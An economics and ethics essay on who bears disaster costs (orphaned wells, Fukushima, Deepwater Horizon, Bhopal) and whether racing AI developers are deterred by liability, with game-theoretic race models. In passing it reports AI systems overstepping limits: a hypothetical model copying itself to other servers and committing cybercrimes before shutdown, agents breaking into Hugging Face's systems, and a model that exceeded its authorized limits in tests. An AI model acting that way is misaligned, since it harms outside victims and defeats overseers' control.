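An unplugged well can leak oil, brine and explosive gas for decades. American law requires the operator to plug it, and regulators demand a bond beforehand, a deposit or guarantee that they keep if the operator abandons the well. These bonds are meant to cover the clean-up when an operator goes bankrupt, but they are much too small. Fifteen states that produce nearly all the country's oil and gas hold $2.7 billion in bonds against a possible clean-up cost of $151.3 billion, according to ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death*. In Kansas, the average bond is less than $13 per well.

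Large companies often sell wells as their output falls, and the wells pass through a series of smaller owners. ProPublica traced this in a New Mexico oil field that a large company, Anadarko, had taken over in the 1960s. The field passed through six more owners before reaching Remnant, a small firm that filed for bankruptcy within four years of arriving in the area. The wells left with Remnant and a related company had brought in about $2 billion over their lives. Plugging them could cost $67 million, about 3% of that, but the two companies had set aside only $1.5 million.

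In 2021 Congress provided $4.7 billion to plug orphaned wells, which have no operator able to do the work. By September 2025, officials had distributed about $1.85 billion of it, and states had plugged 10,257 wells, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Orphaned Wells Program Annual Report to Congress* (2025). States had documented 141,959 orphaned wells by 2023, and there may be another 250,000 to 740,000 undocumented ones.

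The money will not cover the full clean-up. The federal Bureau of Land Management estimates that cleaning up a well costs $71,000 on average, which would put the total for the documented wells alone at about $10 billion. S&P Global's *US releases more funding to tackle growing inventory* (2026) cites an average of $150,000 from a charity that plugs wells, which would raise the total to $21 billion. More wells are also being orphaned. Texas had 10,029 orphaned wells in August 2025, according to the Railroad Commission of Texas' *Oilfield Cleanup Program Annual Report* (2025), and 12,345 the following May.

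The $151.3 billion is what the states would pay if they had to plug every well themselves, not a forecast of what they will pay. Wyoming regulators point out that companies have plugged most of the wells closed there. In New Mexico, ProPublica found that possible costs exceed bonds by $11.8 billion, but KRWG's *Despite new rules, New Mexico's orphaned oil and gas wells multiply* (2026) puts the state's liabilities at $700 million to $1.6 billion. That range is probably lower because it covers only wells that operators have left or seem likely to leave. Carbon Tracker, a research group critical of the industry, has a higher national estimate of $280 billion.

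The federal government raised its minimum bonds for oil and gas leases on federal land in 2024, for the first time in over 60 years, but in June 2026 it proposed returning them to their old levels. The minimum for a single lease would fall from $150,000 to $10,000. The Bureau of Land Management told Utah Public Radio that it would still require higher bonds when necessary (*Lower oil and gas bonds on federal land could cost taxpayers billions*, 2026). It had the same power under the old rules, yet 82% of bonds stayed at the minimum, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Modernized Oil and Gas Bonding Protects American Taxpayers* (2026).

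### The four bills compared

| | Fukushima | Deepwater Horizon | Bhopal | Abandoned US wells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | ¥22 to ¥23.4 trillion (disputed) | $61.6 billion for BP; wider harm unknown | Disputed; India sued for $3.3 billion | $151 to $280 billion if the public plugged every well (disputed) |
| Paid by the company and its insurers | ¥11.6 trillion paid out by TEPCO, nearly all with state money | $44 billion after tax | $470 million | $2.7 billion in state bonds, plus wells that companies plug themselves |
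| Paid by the public | About ¥8 trillion not yet returned, plus interest | $17.6 billion in lost tax | 49.5 billion rupees, by the government's own count (disputed) | $4.7 billion set aside by Congress, plus state money |
| Never recovered by victims | No agreed total | No agreed total | Disputed between the court and survivors | No agreed total for damage from leaks |
| Time taken | 15 years so far; up to 42 years for repayment | 6 years to the final settlement | 4 years to the settlement, 38 to the last ruling | Decades, with no end in sight |

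The official totals do not show the insurers' share separately. The figures for victims are the least reliable, because governments and companies record what they pay, but nobody is responsible for recording the losses they don't cover. Court cases show some of the unrecorded harm from Fukushima. In January 2026, Japan's Supreme Court dismissed appeals in nine group lawsuits by evacuees seeking compensation from the state and TEPCO.

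### How the cost reaches the public

With the wells, the last owner has too little money to pay, and the earlier owners have sold the well and kept their profits. At Bhopal, too, the subsidiary's small assets helped persuade the court to accept a low settlement.

A legal cap on liability affects a rich company the same way that having few assets affects a poor one. Suppose a law limited the hypothetical firm's liability for its $500 billion accident to $75 million. The $1 billion precaution would then save the firm only $375,000 a year in expected damages, no matter how much it owned. The American nuclear industry also operates under a cap.

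A company can usually deduct compensation and clean-up costs from its taxable profits, like any other business expense. The American corporate tax rate was 35% at the time of BP's 2015 settlement, so each dollar BP deducted cost the government 35 cents. About $15.3 billion of the settlement was deductible, according to Claims Journal's *BP Settlement Allows Oil Giant to Write Off $15.3B as Tax Deduction* (2015), so the relief was worth about $5.4 billion. Campaigners asked the Justice Department to forbid the deduction.

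But tax relief doesn't necessarily make a company careless, because the company can deduct the cost of precautions too. After tax at a 35% rate, the invented firm's precaution costs $0.65 billion a year and would save it about $1.6 billion a year in expected damages, if the firm could pay for the whole accident. Tax relief reduces both figures by the same proportion, so the precaution is still worth taking. Taxpayers bear part of the cost, but the firm's choice stays the same if it has enough profit to use the deductions.

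Some harm never appears in any claim. An illness may develop after a settlement, or a victim may have no medical records from the night of the accident. Victims, their families and public hospitals then bear the cost. Because this harm goes unclaimed, a company can expect to pay less for an accident, even when it is solvent and the law sets no cap on liability.

TEPCO avoided insolvency and its liability was not capped, but the government considered it too important to fail. When the rescue plan appeared in 2011, an analyst quoted in Electricity Forum's *TEPCO establishes compensation plan* said its goals were to keep the electricity supply stable, calm financial markets and compensate victims. The first two would have been reasons to rescue TEPCO even if no victims had needed compensation.

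### Why governments pay first, and what companies learn from it

Cleaning up contaminated soil and housing displaced families cannot wait until a court decides who was at fault. A government can send workers and borrow money within days, which a company facing ruin often cannot do. Japan therefore cleaned up much of the contaminated land itself and billed TEPCO under a special law. RNA News' *High bidding rates for decontamination, etc., with many one-party bidders* reported ¥4.2 trillion in claims, of which TEPCO had paid about three-quarters at the time.

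This order of payment is sensible after a disaster, but it weakens the government's position. Once the government has spent the money, it is a creditor like any other and can recover what it is owed only if the company survives and earns profits. Bankruptcy would cost both the government and the shareholders money, so a threat to let the company fail is hard to believe. Lenders and managers can work this out before any accident.

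Shareholders who expect a government rescue have less reason to pay for precautions, because they would lose less of the future profits discussed in the previous section. If the invented firm's shareholders would lose a company worth $1.4 trillion in an accident, halving the chance of one is worth $7 billion a year to them. If they expect a rescue to leave them with 90% of that value, they would lose only $140 billion. The same precaution would then be worth $0.7 billion a year, and they would not want to spend $1 billion on it. The expected rescue creates moral hazard as insurance does, although the government collects no premium and may never have promised anything.

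Lenders who expect the government to rescue a company also have little reason to ask about its safety measures, such as sea walls. By contrast, after the *Apex Oil* ruling, lenders who stood to lose money pressed troubled companies to pollute less.

This does not prove that TEPCO neglected safety because it expected a rescue. Its shares lost most of their value after the accident, so even shareholders who had foreseen both the accident and the rescue would have wanted a safer plant. TEPCO's lenders probably had less reason to want one, since the rescue spared them the losses of a bankruptcy. Other Japanese power companies may also have less incentive to prevent accidents now that they have seen a rescue. A government could reduce this problem by keeping the power plants running while making shareholders and lenders take losses first, but this would frighten financial markets.

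### The company that could pay

BP is the best evidence that the public does not always end up paying. Even after tax relief, the company paid $44 billion, almost 600 times the statutory cap on damages, and it survived without a rescue. It was rich, wanted to keep its valuable business in the United States, and faced a federal government able to prove gross negligence. Union Carbide paid less than a sixtieth of BP's pre-tax total, even after adjusting for inflation, for a disaster that killed hundreds of times as many people. American fines and clean-up rules explain part of the difference, but the harm done plainly did not determine how much each company paid.

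A company's ability to pay makes compensation possible, but does not guarantee that the company will take care to prevent accidents. BP could afford to pay for a very large accident and was still grossly negligent. The liability cap may have made a spill look cheaper than it turned out to be, or the people making decisions on the rig may not have been considering BP's finances at all.

These cases show that costs can reach the public by each of these routes, even when a company's legal liability is unlimited. But four cases are too few to show how often the public pays or what share, and they are a biased sample. Auditors, courts and journalists documented them unusually well, partly because so much public money was at stake. In less visible disasters, victims may have borne nearly all the cost. The sample also leaves out any accidents that companies avoided because the threat of liability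 made them careful.

These past disasters are least useful as a guide to harm on the scale of the hypothetical $500 billion accident. Fukushima, the most expensive of the three sudden disasters, cost less than a third of that amount, and Japan could still borrow enough to pay first and wait decades to be repaid.

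## Does competition cancel the incentive that liability creates?

Competition may be one reason companies that can pay for an accident, such as BP, are still careless. Even a company that expects to pay for every dollar of harm may skip a precaution if taking it would let a rival get ahead. But competition can also encourage care, because customers may leave a company whose products hurt them. Which effect is stronger depends mainly on who suffers the harm and how much a company gains by being first.

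### Customers as a check on carelessness

After a fatal crash, fewer people fly. An airline therefore has a reason to maintain its planes even if nobody sues it. Trout, reviewing the economics of accidents, finds that liability often adds fairly little when the victims are customers, because buyers avoid products they know to be dangerous or pay less for them. This works only if buyers can judge how safe a product is. When they can't, they have to go by the company's reputation, which gives companies less reason to be careful as the number of competitors grows.

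AI companies already have a commercial reason to fix the faults their customers notice. For example, chatbots sometimes present invented facts as true, which makes banks and other cautious businesses reluctant to rely on them. A company that solved this problem would win a lot of business.

Customers have much less reason to care about harm to outsiders. Trout gives the example of a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits major cybercrimes before anyone can shut it down. The victims have bought nothing from the developer, so they cannot respond by switching to a competitor. Preventing such a rare accident also does little to make the product more attractive to customers. Market pressure therefore does the least to prevent harm to outsiders, so liability matters most there.

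Trout believes that AI companies neglect these rare disasters in particular. He cites a survey in which about 70% of machine learning experts said safety research should have more priority. When the question also mentioned everyday problems such as biased decisions, fewer chose "much more". The survey is some evidence of what experts think companies neglect, but it does not measure what companies spend.

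The reward for speed also varies. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists several advantages of being first. The leader can secure scarce chips and researchers, and its customers may find it inconvenient to switch later. But a company that comes second can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some economists think these advantages are often greater. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally compete by cutting safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI, think the most likely explanation is that regulation, lawsuits and customers make drug companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products.

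Start-ups have a further reason to hurry. Evans and Gilpatric, whom Trout cites, found that a company takes more care when an accident is the most likely cause of bankruptcy, and less when low profits are. An AI start-up that is losing money may close next year if it falls behind, long before anyone could sue it over a disaster that happens in ten years.

### Two firms that can both pay

Suppose the invented firm has one identical rival. Each could cause its own $500 billion accident and could pay for all the harm. The precaution still costs $1 billion a year and reduces a firm's expected damages by $2.5 billion. But it also slows the firm down, so a firm that takes it alone loses a further $3 billion a year in profits to its rival.

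The table gives one firm's yearly gain or loss, compared with what it would earn if both took the precaution.

| | The rival takes the precaution | The rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
| The firm takes the precaution | $0 | −$3 billion |
| The firm skips it | +$1.5 billion | −$1.5 billion |

A firm that skips the precaution alone saves $1 billion, takes $3 billion from its rival and adds $2.5 billion to its expected damages, so it gains $1.5 billion. If both skip it, neither takes anything from the other, and each loses $1.5 billion. That is still better than being careful while the rival skips it, which loses the firm $3 billion. Skipping the precaution therefore leaves a firm $1.5 billion better off whatever its rival does. Both firms skip it and end up worse off than if both had been careful, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

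Liability would change the outcome only if being careful saved the firm more than $4 billion a year in expected damages, because the precaution costs $1 billion and loses the firm $3 billion in profits. That is 1.6 times the $2.5 billion of expected harm that the precaution prevents. A court would have to award more than $800 billion for an accident that caused $500 billion of harm, and a firm with only $500 billion could not pay. The court would also need to estimate how much business the firm would have lost by being careful. If courts applied the same multiple to firms that face no race, those firms would spend up to $4 billion on a precaution that prevents only $2.5 billion of harm.

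The careful firm loses the $3 billion, but society does not, because the rival gains the same amount. Society still loses $1.5 billion a year for each firm that skips the precaution. If the precaution also delays a useful product, customers lose too, and their loss belongs in the calculation alongside the $1 billion.

Ordinary full liability is still enough to make both firms take the precaution in versions of this example where the careful firm would lose less than $1.5 billion a year to its rival.

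Liability can also help when it is too weak to make either firm take the precaution on its own. Each firm would gain $1.5 billion a year from a rule that forced both to take it, so both have a reason to support such a rule. If each firm owned only $20 billion, skipping the precaution would add just $0.1 billion to its expected damages. Both would then be $0.9 billion a year better off without the rule and would have a reason to oppose it.

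### An early model of the AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

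A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team does not mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If all n teams choose the same level of safety, s, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. But the cut also makes its AI more dangerous if it wins, which costs it ε/n on average. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

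s = µ/(en)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Adding teams or enmity makes the race more dangerous. A larger µ makes it safer, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2 and enmity is at its maximum of 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
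| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information about teams' capabilities increases the danger because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has more reason to cut safety. Extra teams also usually increase the danger, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

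Armstrong and colleagues did not include liability, but their first case is easy to extend to cover it. If a winner that causes a disaster must also pay damages worth half as much as a success, the chance of disaster with five teams falls from 60% to 27%. If the damages are worth one and a half times a success, it falls to zero. Liability still reduces the risk in this race, although the damages needed to remove all of it are larger than the prize.

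### Newer models with different rules

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models a race between two players to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. If the system fails, both players suffer the same harm, D, whichever of them deployed it. A player deciding whether to go first or second faces D either way, so in this model making the disaster bigger does not slow the race.

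For example, suppose that deployment costs $10 billion and has a 90% chance of working, and that a failure would cost each player $1 trillion. In Tan's model, a player deploys once the prize exceeds about $11 billion. But deployment is worthwhile for that player only if the prize exceeds $122 billion, and for the two players together only if it exceeds $233 billion.

Liability can change this because only the player who deploys has to pay. Tan calculates that the payment must equal the combined harm to both players (2D, or $2 trillion in this example), plus any harm to others. Tan acknowledges that nobody could put up that much money in advance, but argues that a smaller sum would still make players wait longer.

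Tan's proposal may need less money than the 2D figure, which assumes that the developer loses the money only when the system fails. Under the proposal, a developer would hand over the sum before deployment and lose it by deploying without an independent safety certificate, even if no disaster followed. A certain loss of $200 billion would have the same effect as a 10% chance of losing $2 trillion.

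D drops out only because someone will deploy regardless of what either player decides. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that watch each other and can speed up or pause at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and when the leading firm's technology gets too far ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is intermediate, they may race or hold back. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the leader pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up.

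A more dangerous technology can therefore restrain these firms, although it does not restrain Tan's players. The firms in this model care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms also bore some of society's losses, which is what liability is meant to achieve. They also find that restraint is harder when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that stops holding back can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose their level of safety only once and cannot respond to what others do later.

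Gan (2026) roughly estimates these effects in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Three AI companies race from automating machine learning engineering to building AI that surpasses human experts in every field. A catastrophe would destroy the value of all three companies, but each considers only its own third of the loss. They finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If each company had to count the loss to all three, the chance would fall to 33%, even with competition. Removing the reward for speed instead would reduce it to 12%. A common speed limit, chosen to maximize the companies' joint value, would reduce it to 6% and lengthen the race to 69 months.

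The drop from 75% to 33% is the closest Gan's model comes to modelling liability, and it suggests that competition weakens the incentive without cancelling it. The exact numbers deserve little weight, because Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the companies would spend half their computing power on research. The model also leaves out harm to the public.

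Gan finds that safety measures lose some of their effect in a race. If all three companies had to raise the share of computing power they use for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. It would fall further if they did not respond by racing faster.

### What makes restraint likelier

Askell and colleagues name five conditions that help companies be careful together: the companies trust one another, they all gain a lot if everyone is careful, a company that is careful alone loses little, a company that cheats gains little, and they all lose a lot if nobody is careful. In the two-firm example, higher damages reduce the gain from cheating and increase the loss when both firms are careless, but they don't change the $3 billion that a firm loses by being careful alone.

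Companies may also police one another to protect a shared reputation. In 1979 a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and the public backlash hurt the whole American nuclear industry. Plant owners realized that an accident at any one plant could ruin them all, so they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and share good practice. According to Trout, the institute once got two top executives at a plant owner removed by passing damaging information to the federal regulator.

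This is a success for self-regulation, but AI companies may struggle to repeat it. The nuclear industry acted only after a serious accident, and its regulator could take away a plant's licence. Most American electricity companies at the time also had regional monopolies, so a careful company did not lose customers to a careless one, whereas AI companies compete for many of the same customers.

Safety research raises a different problem, because rivals can often use a discovery without paying for it. Suppose a research project costs $3 billion a year and would reduce each of the two firms' expected damages by $2.5 billion. Together they would save $5 billion, but neither will pay $3 billion to save itself $2.5 billion, even though both are fully liable. If they split the cost, each gains $1 billion. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) concedes that liability alone cannot solve this problem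 and suggests prizes, public subsidies and private donations.

### How AI companies behaved in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, the company would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This fits the two-firm example, since a company loses far less by pausing when no rival is close. But it does not show that liability had failed, because no AI catastrophe had yet tested what a developer would have to pay.

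OpenAI slowed down, at least briefly, after its AI agents broke into the systems of the AI model host Hugging Face in July. It paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It later shelved a model planned for October that had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

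OpenAI's two-week delay shows that a leading company can accept a pause in the middle of a close race, though this one was short. It is hard to tell how much the fear of lawsuits contributed, because OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back. Paying customers would not want a model that exceeds its instructions.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow the development of AI so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed an open letter asking the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development.

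Companies in a race like the one between the two invented firms would say much the same. Each would prefer to slow down, but only if the others did too. But a company gives up very little by voicing public support, so that support is weak evidence of what it would sacrifice. Fudenberg and Koh also mention critics who warn that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

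On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits. It has no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan argues that it will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from going faster.

Two months later, Anthropic had delayed training its next model and was asking for mandatory checks on AI, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* If its rivals carried on, Anthropic may have lost ground to them, which a company concerned only with profit would try to avoid. Askell and colleagues point out that people who run and work at AI companies also care about the harm they might do. A company may also delay a model for ordinary technical or commercial reasons. Whatever the motive, Gan's model suggests that one company's restraint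 reduces the risk much less than a rule for everyone would, because its rivals slow down only partly.

### Agreements between competitors

The two invented firms could solve their problem by both agreeing to take the precaution. However, antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, because companies often use them to raise prices or keep better products off the market. Askell and colleagues stress that companies can cooperate on safety and still compete on everything else. An agreement to run the same safety tests would be easier to defend on this basis than one to delay new products, which looks much more like a cartel.

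A safety motive may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a professional engineering society's ban on price competition among its members. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court replied that companies cannot defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous could face the same objection.

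A waiver from the antitrust laws would remove this risk, but the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce them, has objected to one. The objection makes a private agreement to slow down riskier for the companies, but it does not settle how a court would treat a narrower agreement on safety testing. The government could also impose the same limit on every company by law, and companies that simply obey a law are not making an agreement with one another.

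### Rivals abroad

A domestic law may not apply to a foreign rival. Suppose one of the two invented firms is abroad and never pays damages. It always skips the precaution, so the domestic firm loses $3 billion a year by being careful and only $1.5 billion by being careless. Raising the domestic firm's expected liability above $4 billion would make it careful, but the foreign firm would remain as dangerous as before and would gain $3 billion a year. If the foreign firm then expanded, total risk could rise.

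Weil warns that strict liability in one country could push AI development into others. Victims could still sue a foreign developer in their own courts, but they might not be able to collect if the developer owned little there. Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments. Even without a treaty, a foreign company that does a lot of business in a country usually has money or property there that a court can seize. Victims are less likely to collect from a developer that does no business in their country and lets people download its model.

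Liability also has little influence on governments. Many are immune from lawsuits, and Weil notes that officials respond more to politics than to the threat of damages. Tan's two players are meant to represent the United States and China, and no court could make either country pay for a global disaster.

Whether a foreign rival cancels the incentive that domestic liability creates depends on how much business the rival could take. If the careful domestic firm would lose only $1 billion a year to the rival, the precaution would cost $2 billion in total, including the lost business, and save $2.5 billion in expected damages, so a fully liable firm would still take it.

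## Is a developer to blame for a risk that rivals would take anyway?

Competition may explain why a company takes a risk without excusing it. Developers who want an excuse often point to their rivals and say that if one company refused to build a dangerous technology, another would build it instead. This is the argument from replaceability:

1. Somebody will build the technology whatever this company does.
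2. The company's refusal would therefore change nothing.
3. So the company does no wrong by building it.

A more ambitious version holds that a careful company ought to take part, because a careless one may win if it stays out.

### Would refusing change anything?

Glover (2003, the Polish translation of his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*) discusses a scientist who takes a job improving chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that his country should not do this research but points out, correctly, that someone else would take the job if he refused. Glover is uneasy with this argument because a hired killer could also use it.

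The first premise looks weaker once "the technology" is described precisely. Somebody will probably build very powerful AI eventually, but that does not mean another developer would release an equally capable model this year with the same safeguards missing.

A company can reduce risk by stopping even if it is nearly sure that a rival would replace it. Suppose a hypothetical firm runs its technology without a precaution, causing $5 billion a year in expected harm, and is 90% sure that an identical rival would take its place if it stopped. Stopping would still reduce expected harm by $0.5 billion a year. If replacement were certain but took a year, stopping would prevent $5 billion in expected harm.

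The argument also assumes that the rival's risk would replace the company's own. In the two-firm example, each firm can cause its own accident, so a firm that skips the precaution adds $2.5 billion a year to expected harm whatever its rival does. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the limitations of its 737 Max, and people died as a result. Airbus would not have caused those crashes if Boeing had been honest. The argument is stronger in a race with a single winner, where only one system could cause a disaster.

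Delay can matter even in that kind of race. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Amodei thinks another year or two before AI reaches what he calls "critical levels" could reduce the risk substantially, if developers used the time to make it safer. One company can rarely gain that much time alone, but a leader that is six months ahead can delay the most advanced systems by about six months before a rival catches up. A company in fifth place may not delay them at all, so the excuse that rivals would take the risk anyway is weakest for the leaders.

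A refusal can also influence other people. Glover's scientist might make weapons research less respectable among his colleagues, and he would be free to campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Most scientists have little influence, but Glover thinks someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could have a lot. Glover also describes spirals, such as a run on a currency, in which each person who sells makes others more likely to sell.

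Leading AI companies have some of Russell's influence. Within a nine-hour span in September 2026, the four biggest all endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Anthropic also promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and OpenAI said it would do the same (Los Angeles Times, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). But voicing support and admitting evaluators are much smaller sacrifices than giving up a lead.

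Glover concedes that these effects do not always favour refusing. A scientist with no influence, a large family and no other job offer might do more good by taking the work.

### If refusing would change nothing, is building it acceptable?

Glover argues as a consequentialist here, judging actions by their effects. According to *Making No Difference* (2021), a Pomona College course summary of his paper, he accepts that an action isn't wrong if it really makes no difference. But he thinks people often mistake a small difference for none.

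Glover imagines a village where 100 armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch. The bandits later feel guilty, so on their next raid each takes a single bean from each of 100 bowls. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, and every bandit believes he has harmed no one. But each bowl held 100 beans, so the villagers have again lost their whole lunch. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. A developer that adds slightly to a risk created by many companies is in a similar position.

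The replaceable developer claims to do no harm, whereas the bandits each do a little. Parfit (1984) addressed this harder case in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*. Suppose two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Parfit argued that each gunman acted wrongly, even though neither made a difference to whether the man died, because their actions together killed him.

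In *Parfit and Moral Mathematics*, Shrader-Frechette (1987) objected that it is hard to work out each member's responsibility from the total effect of a group's actions. Parfit later changed his mind, writing in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), that "the mistake was mine" and that moral reasoning never needs to appeal to what people do together.

Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, has a simpler objection. If "someone else would have done it" excuses one person, it also excuses everyone else who would have done it, so nobody would be responsible for something that several people were willing to do. Thompson therefore counts an action as a cause of harm if, with no other sufficient cause present, the harm would not have happened without it. By this test both gunmen caused the death. The developer has a weaker excuse than either gunman, because its rival has not yet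 taken the risk.

Thompson's objection is convincing about blame after a disaster, but it does not settle what a company should do beforehand if refusing really would leave everyone equally exposed. A person can still refuse on what Glover calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that lies may come into the world, but not through him. Glover objects that other people may suffer for the sake of the refuser's moral purity.

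### Taking part to keep someone worse from winning

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a traveller called Jim who arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The officer says that if Jim shoots one of them himself, the other nineteen will go free, but if he refuses, all twenty will die. Williams thought it was not obvious that Jim should accept, while Glover thinks he should.

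A developer that joins a race to keep a careless company from winning faces a choice like Jim's, but it is much less certain than Jim of what will happen if it refuses. It also stands to gain from racing, whereas Jim gains nothing by shooting.

Suppose a careless company with no rivals has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. A careful company then joins the race, is equally likely to win, and has a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster if it wins. The overall chance falls to 0.75%. But if the competition makes the careless company hurry, so that its own risk if it wins rises to 1.5%, the overall chance returns to 1%. If the careless company's risk rises above 1.5%, the world is more dangerous than if the careful company had stayed out. In most versions of Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra teams do increase the danger.

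The newcomer must also stay careful. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause suggests how hard that is when rivals are close. Glover describes a scientist who takes the weapons job intending to work as slowly as he can without being fired, and doubts that anyone can keep up such a deception for years without it affecting the rest of his life. A company that joins a race to make it safer has a related difficulty, because it must persuade investors that it will win and the public that it will hold back. Every competitor can also believe that it is more careful than the rest, which can't be true of them all.

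A sound argument for taking part does not justify every risk the company then takes. A company may need to stay near the front to have any influence, but that need justifies skipping the $1 billion precaution only if taking the precaution would make the company lose that position.

In Williams's story the captives beg Jim to accept the offer, but no AI developer has asked the people it puts at risk whether they agree. A developer's customers accept its terms of service, but other people haven't agreed to anything. Voters elect the governments that permit the race, which gives the race some authority in the developer's own country and none elsewhere. The developer could reply that people would agree if asked, since it is reducing their risk. That is more believable if the risk does fall and the developer will pay for any harm it causes.

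### Can the labs slow down any time they want to?

In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent opposed protecting AI companies from liability. He said that the government would not absolve them of responsibility and that they "can slow down any time they want to" (Pringle 2026, *Scott Bessent*).

Bessent is literally right, because no law makes OpenAI or Anthropic train another model, and both have paused some of their work. Thompson is also sceptical of officials who say they had no choice. He compares them to Aristotle's sea captain, who in a storm must either throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain dislikes both options, but he still chooses between them. He may also be responsible for having sailed in bad weather. Similarly, a company that raised billions by promising to be first helped to create the pressure it now complains of.

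The companies reply that if one firm slows down, others will take the lead. The slower firm could lose customers and researchers, and with them its influence over how others build AI. The Los Angeles Times reports that the companies could in theory slow down at any time, but face pressure not to from domestic competition, planned share sales and a White House that doesn't want to fall behind China. Amodei wrote that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or places it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*.

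Bessent shares some of this concern. He told a congressional committee that "it does matter whether the good guys or the bad guys have this", as Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reported. If America has a reason to stay ahead, an American company has some reason not to drop out. But he can consistently want American companies to lead and to bear the cost of their mistakes. He told the same committee that the best guarantee of safety is for AI's creators to be liable for what they build, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*.

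Bessent and the companies are partly answering different questions. He is addressing whether a company can slow down, and they are addressing what slowing down alone would achieve. A company can be free to slow down and still reduce the risk very little by doing so. The companies' reply is stronger against stopping altogether than against slowing slightly. Amodei himself wrote that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. But he was describing a limit that countries would adopt together, and a company acting alone would give up more.

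### Why an excuse does not cancel the bill

A justification is a claim that an action was right, all things considered, as when an ambulance driver speeds to save a patient. An excuse is a claim that someone deserves less blame for a wrong action, as when somebody lies because of a threat. The replaceability argument, that rivals would take the risk anyway, is meant as a justification. If it fails, fear of bankruptcy may still partly excuse the company.

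Thompson discusses two traditional excuses, ignorance and compulsion. Ignorance does not excuse an executive who chose not to know or neglected to find out. An executive who did not foresee the exact mistake is still not excused if he should have known that such mistakes were likely, for example because his staff had strong reasons to finish quickly.

AI companies would struggle to claim they were unaware of the risk. Pringle reports that Evan Hubinger, a leading safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at up to 10%. This candour should not make Anthropic more blameworthy than a silent rival, so blame should depend on what each company ought to have known.

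A company can also owe money without having done anything wrong. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation*, a 1910 Minnesota case, a crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a violent storm, and the waves drove the ship against the dock, damaging the dock. The court thought the crew had acted prudently but still made the shipping company pay, because it had saved its ship at the dock owner's expense.

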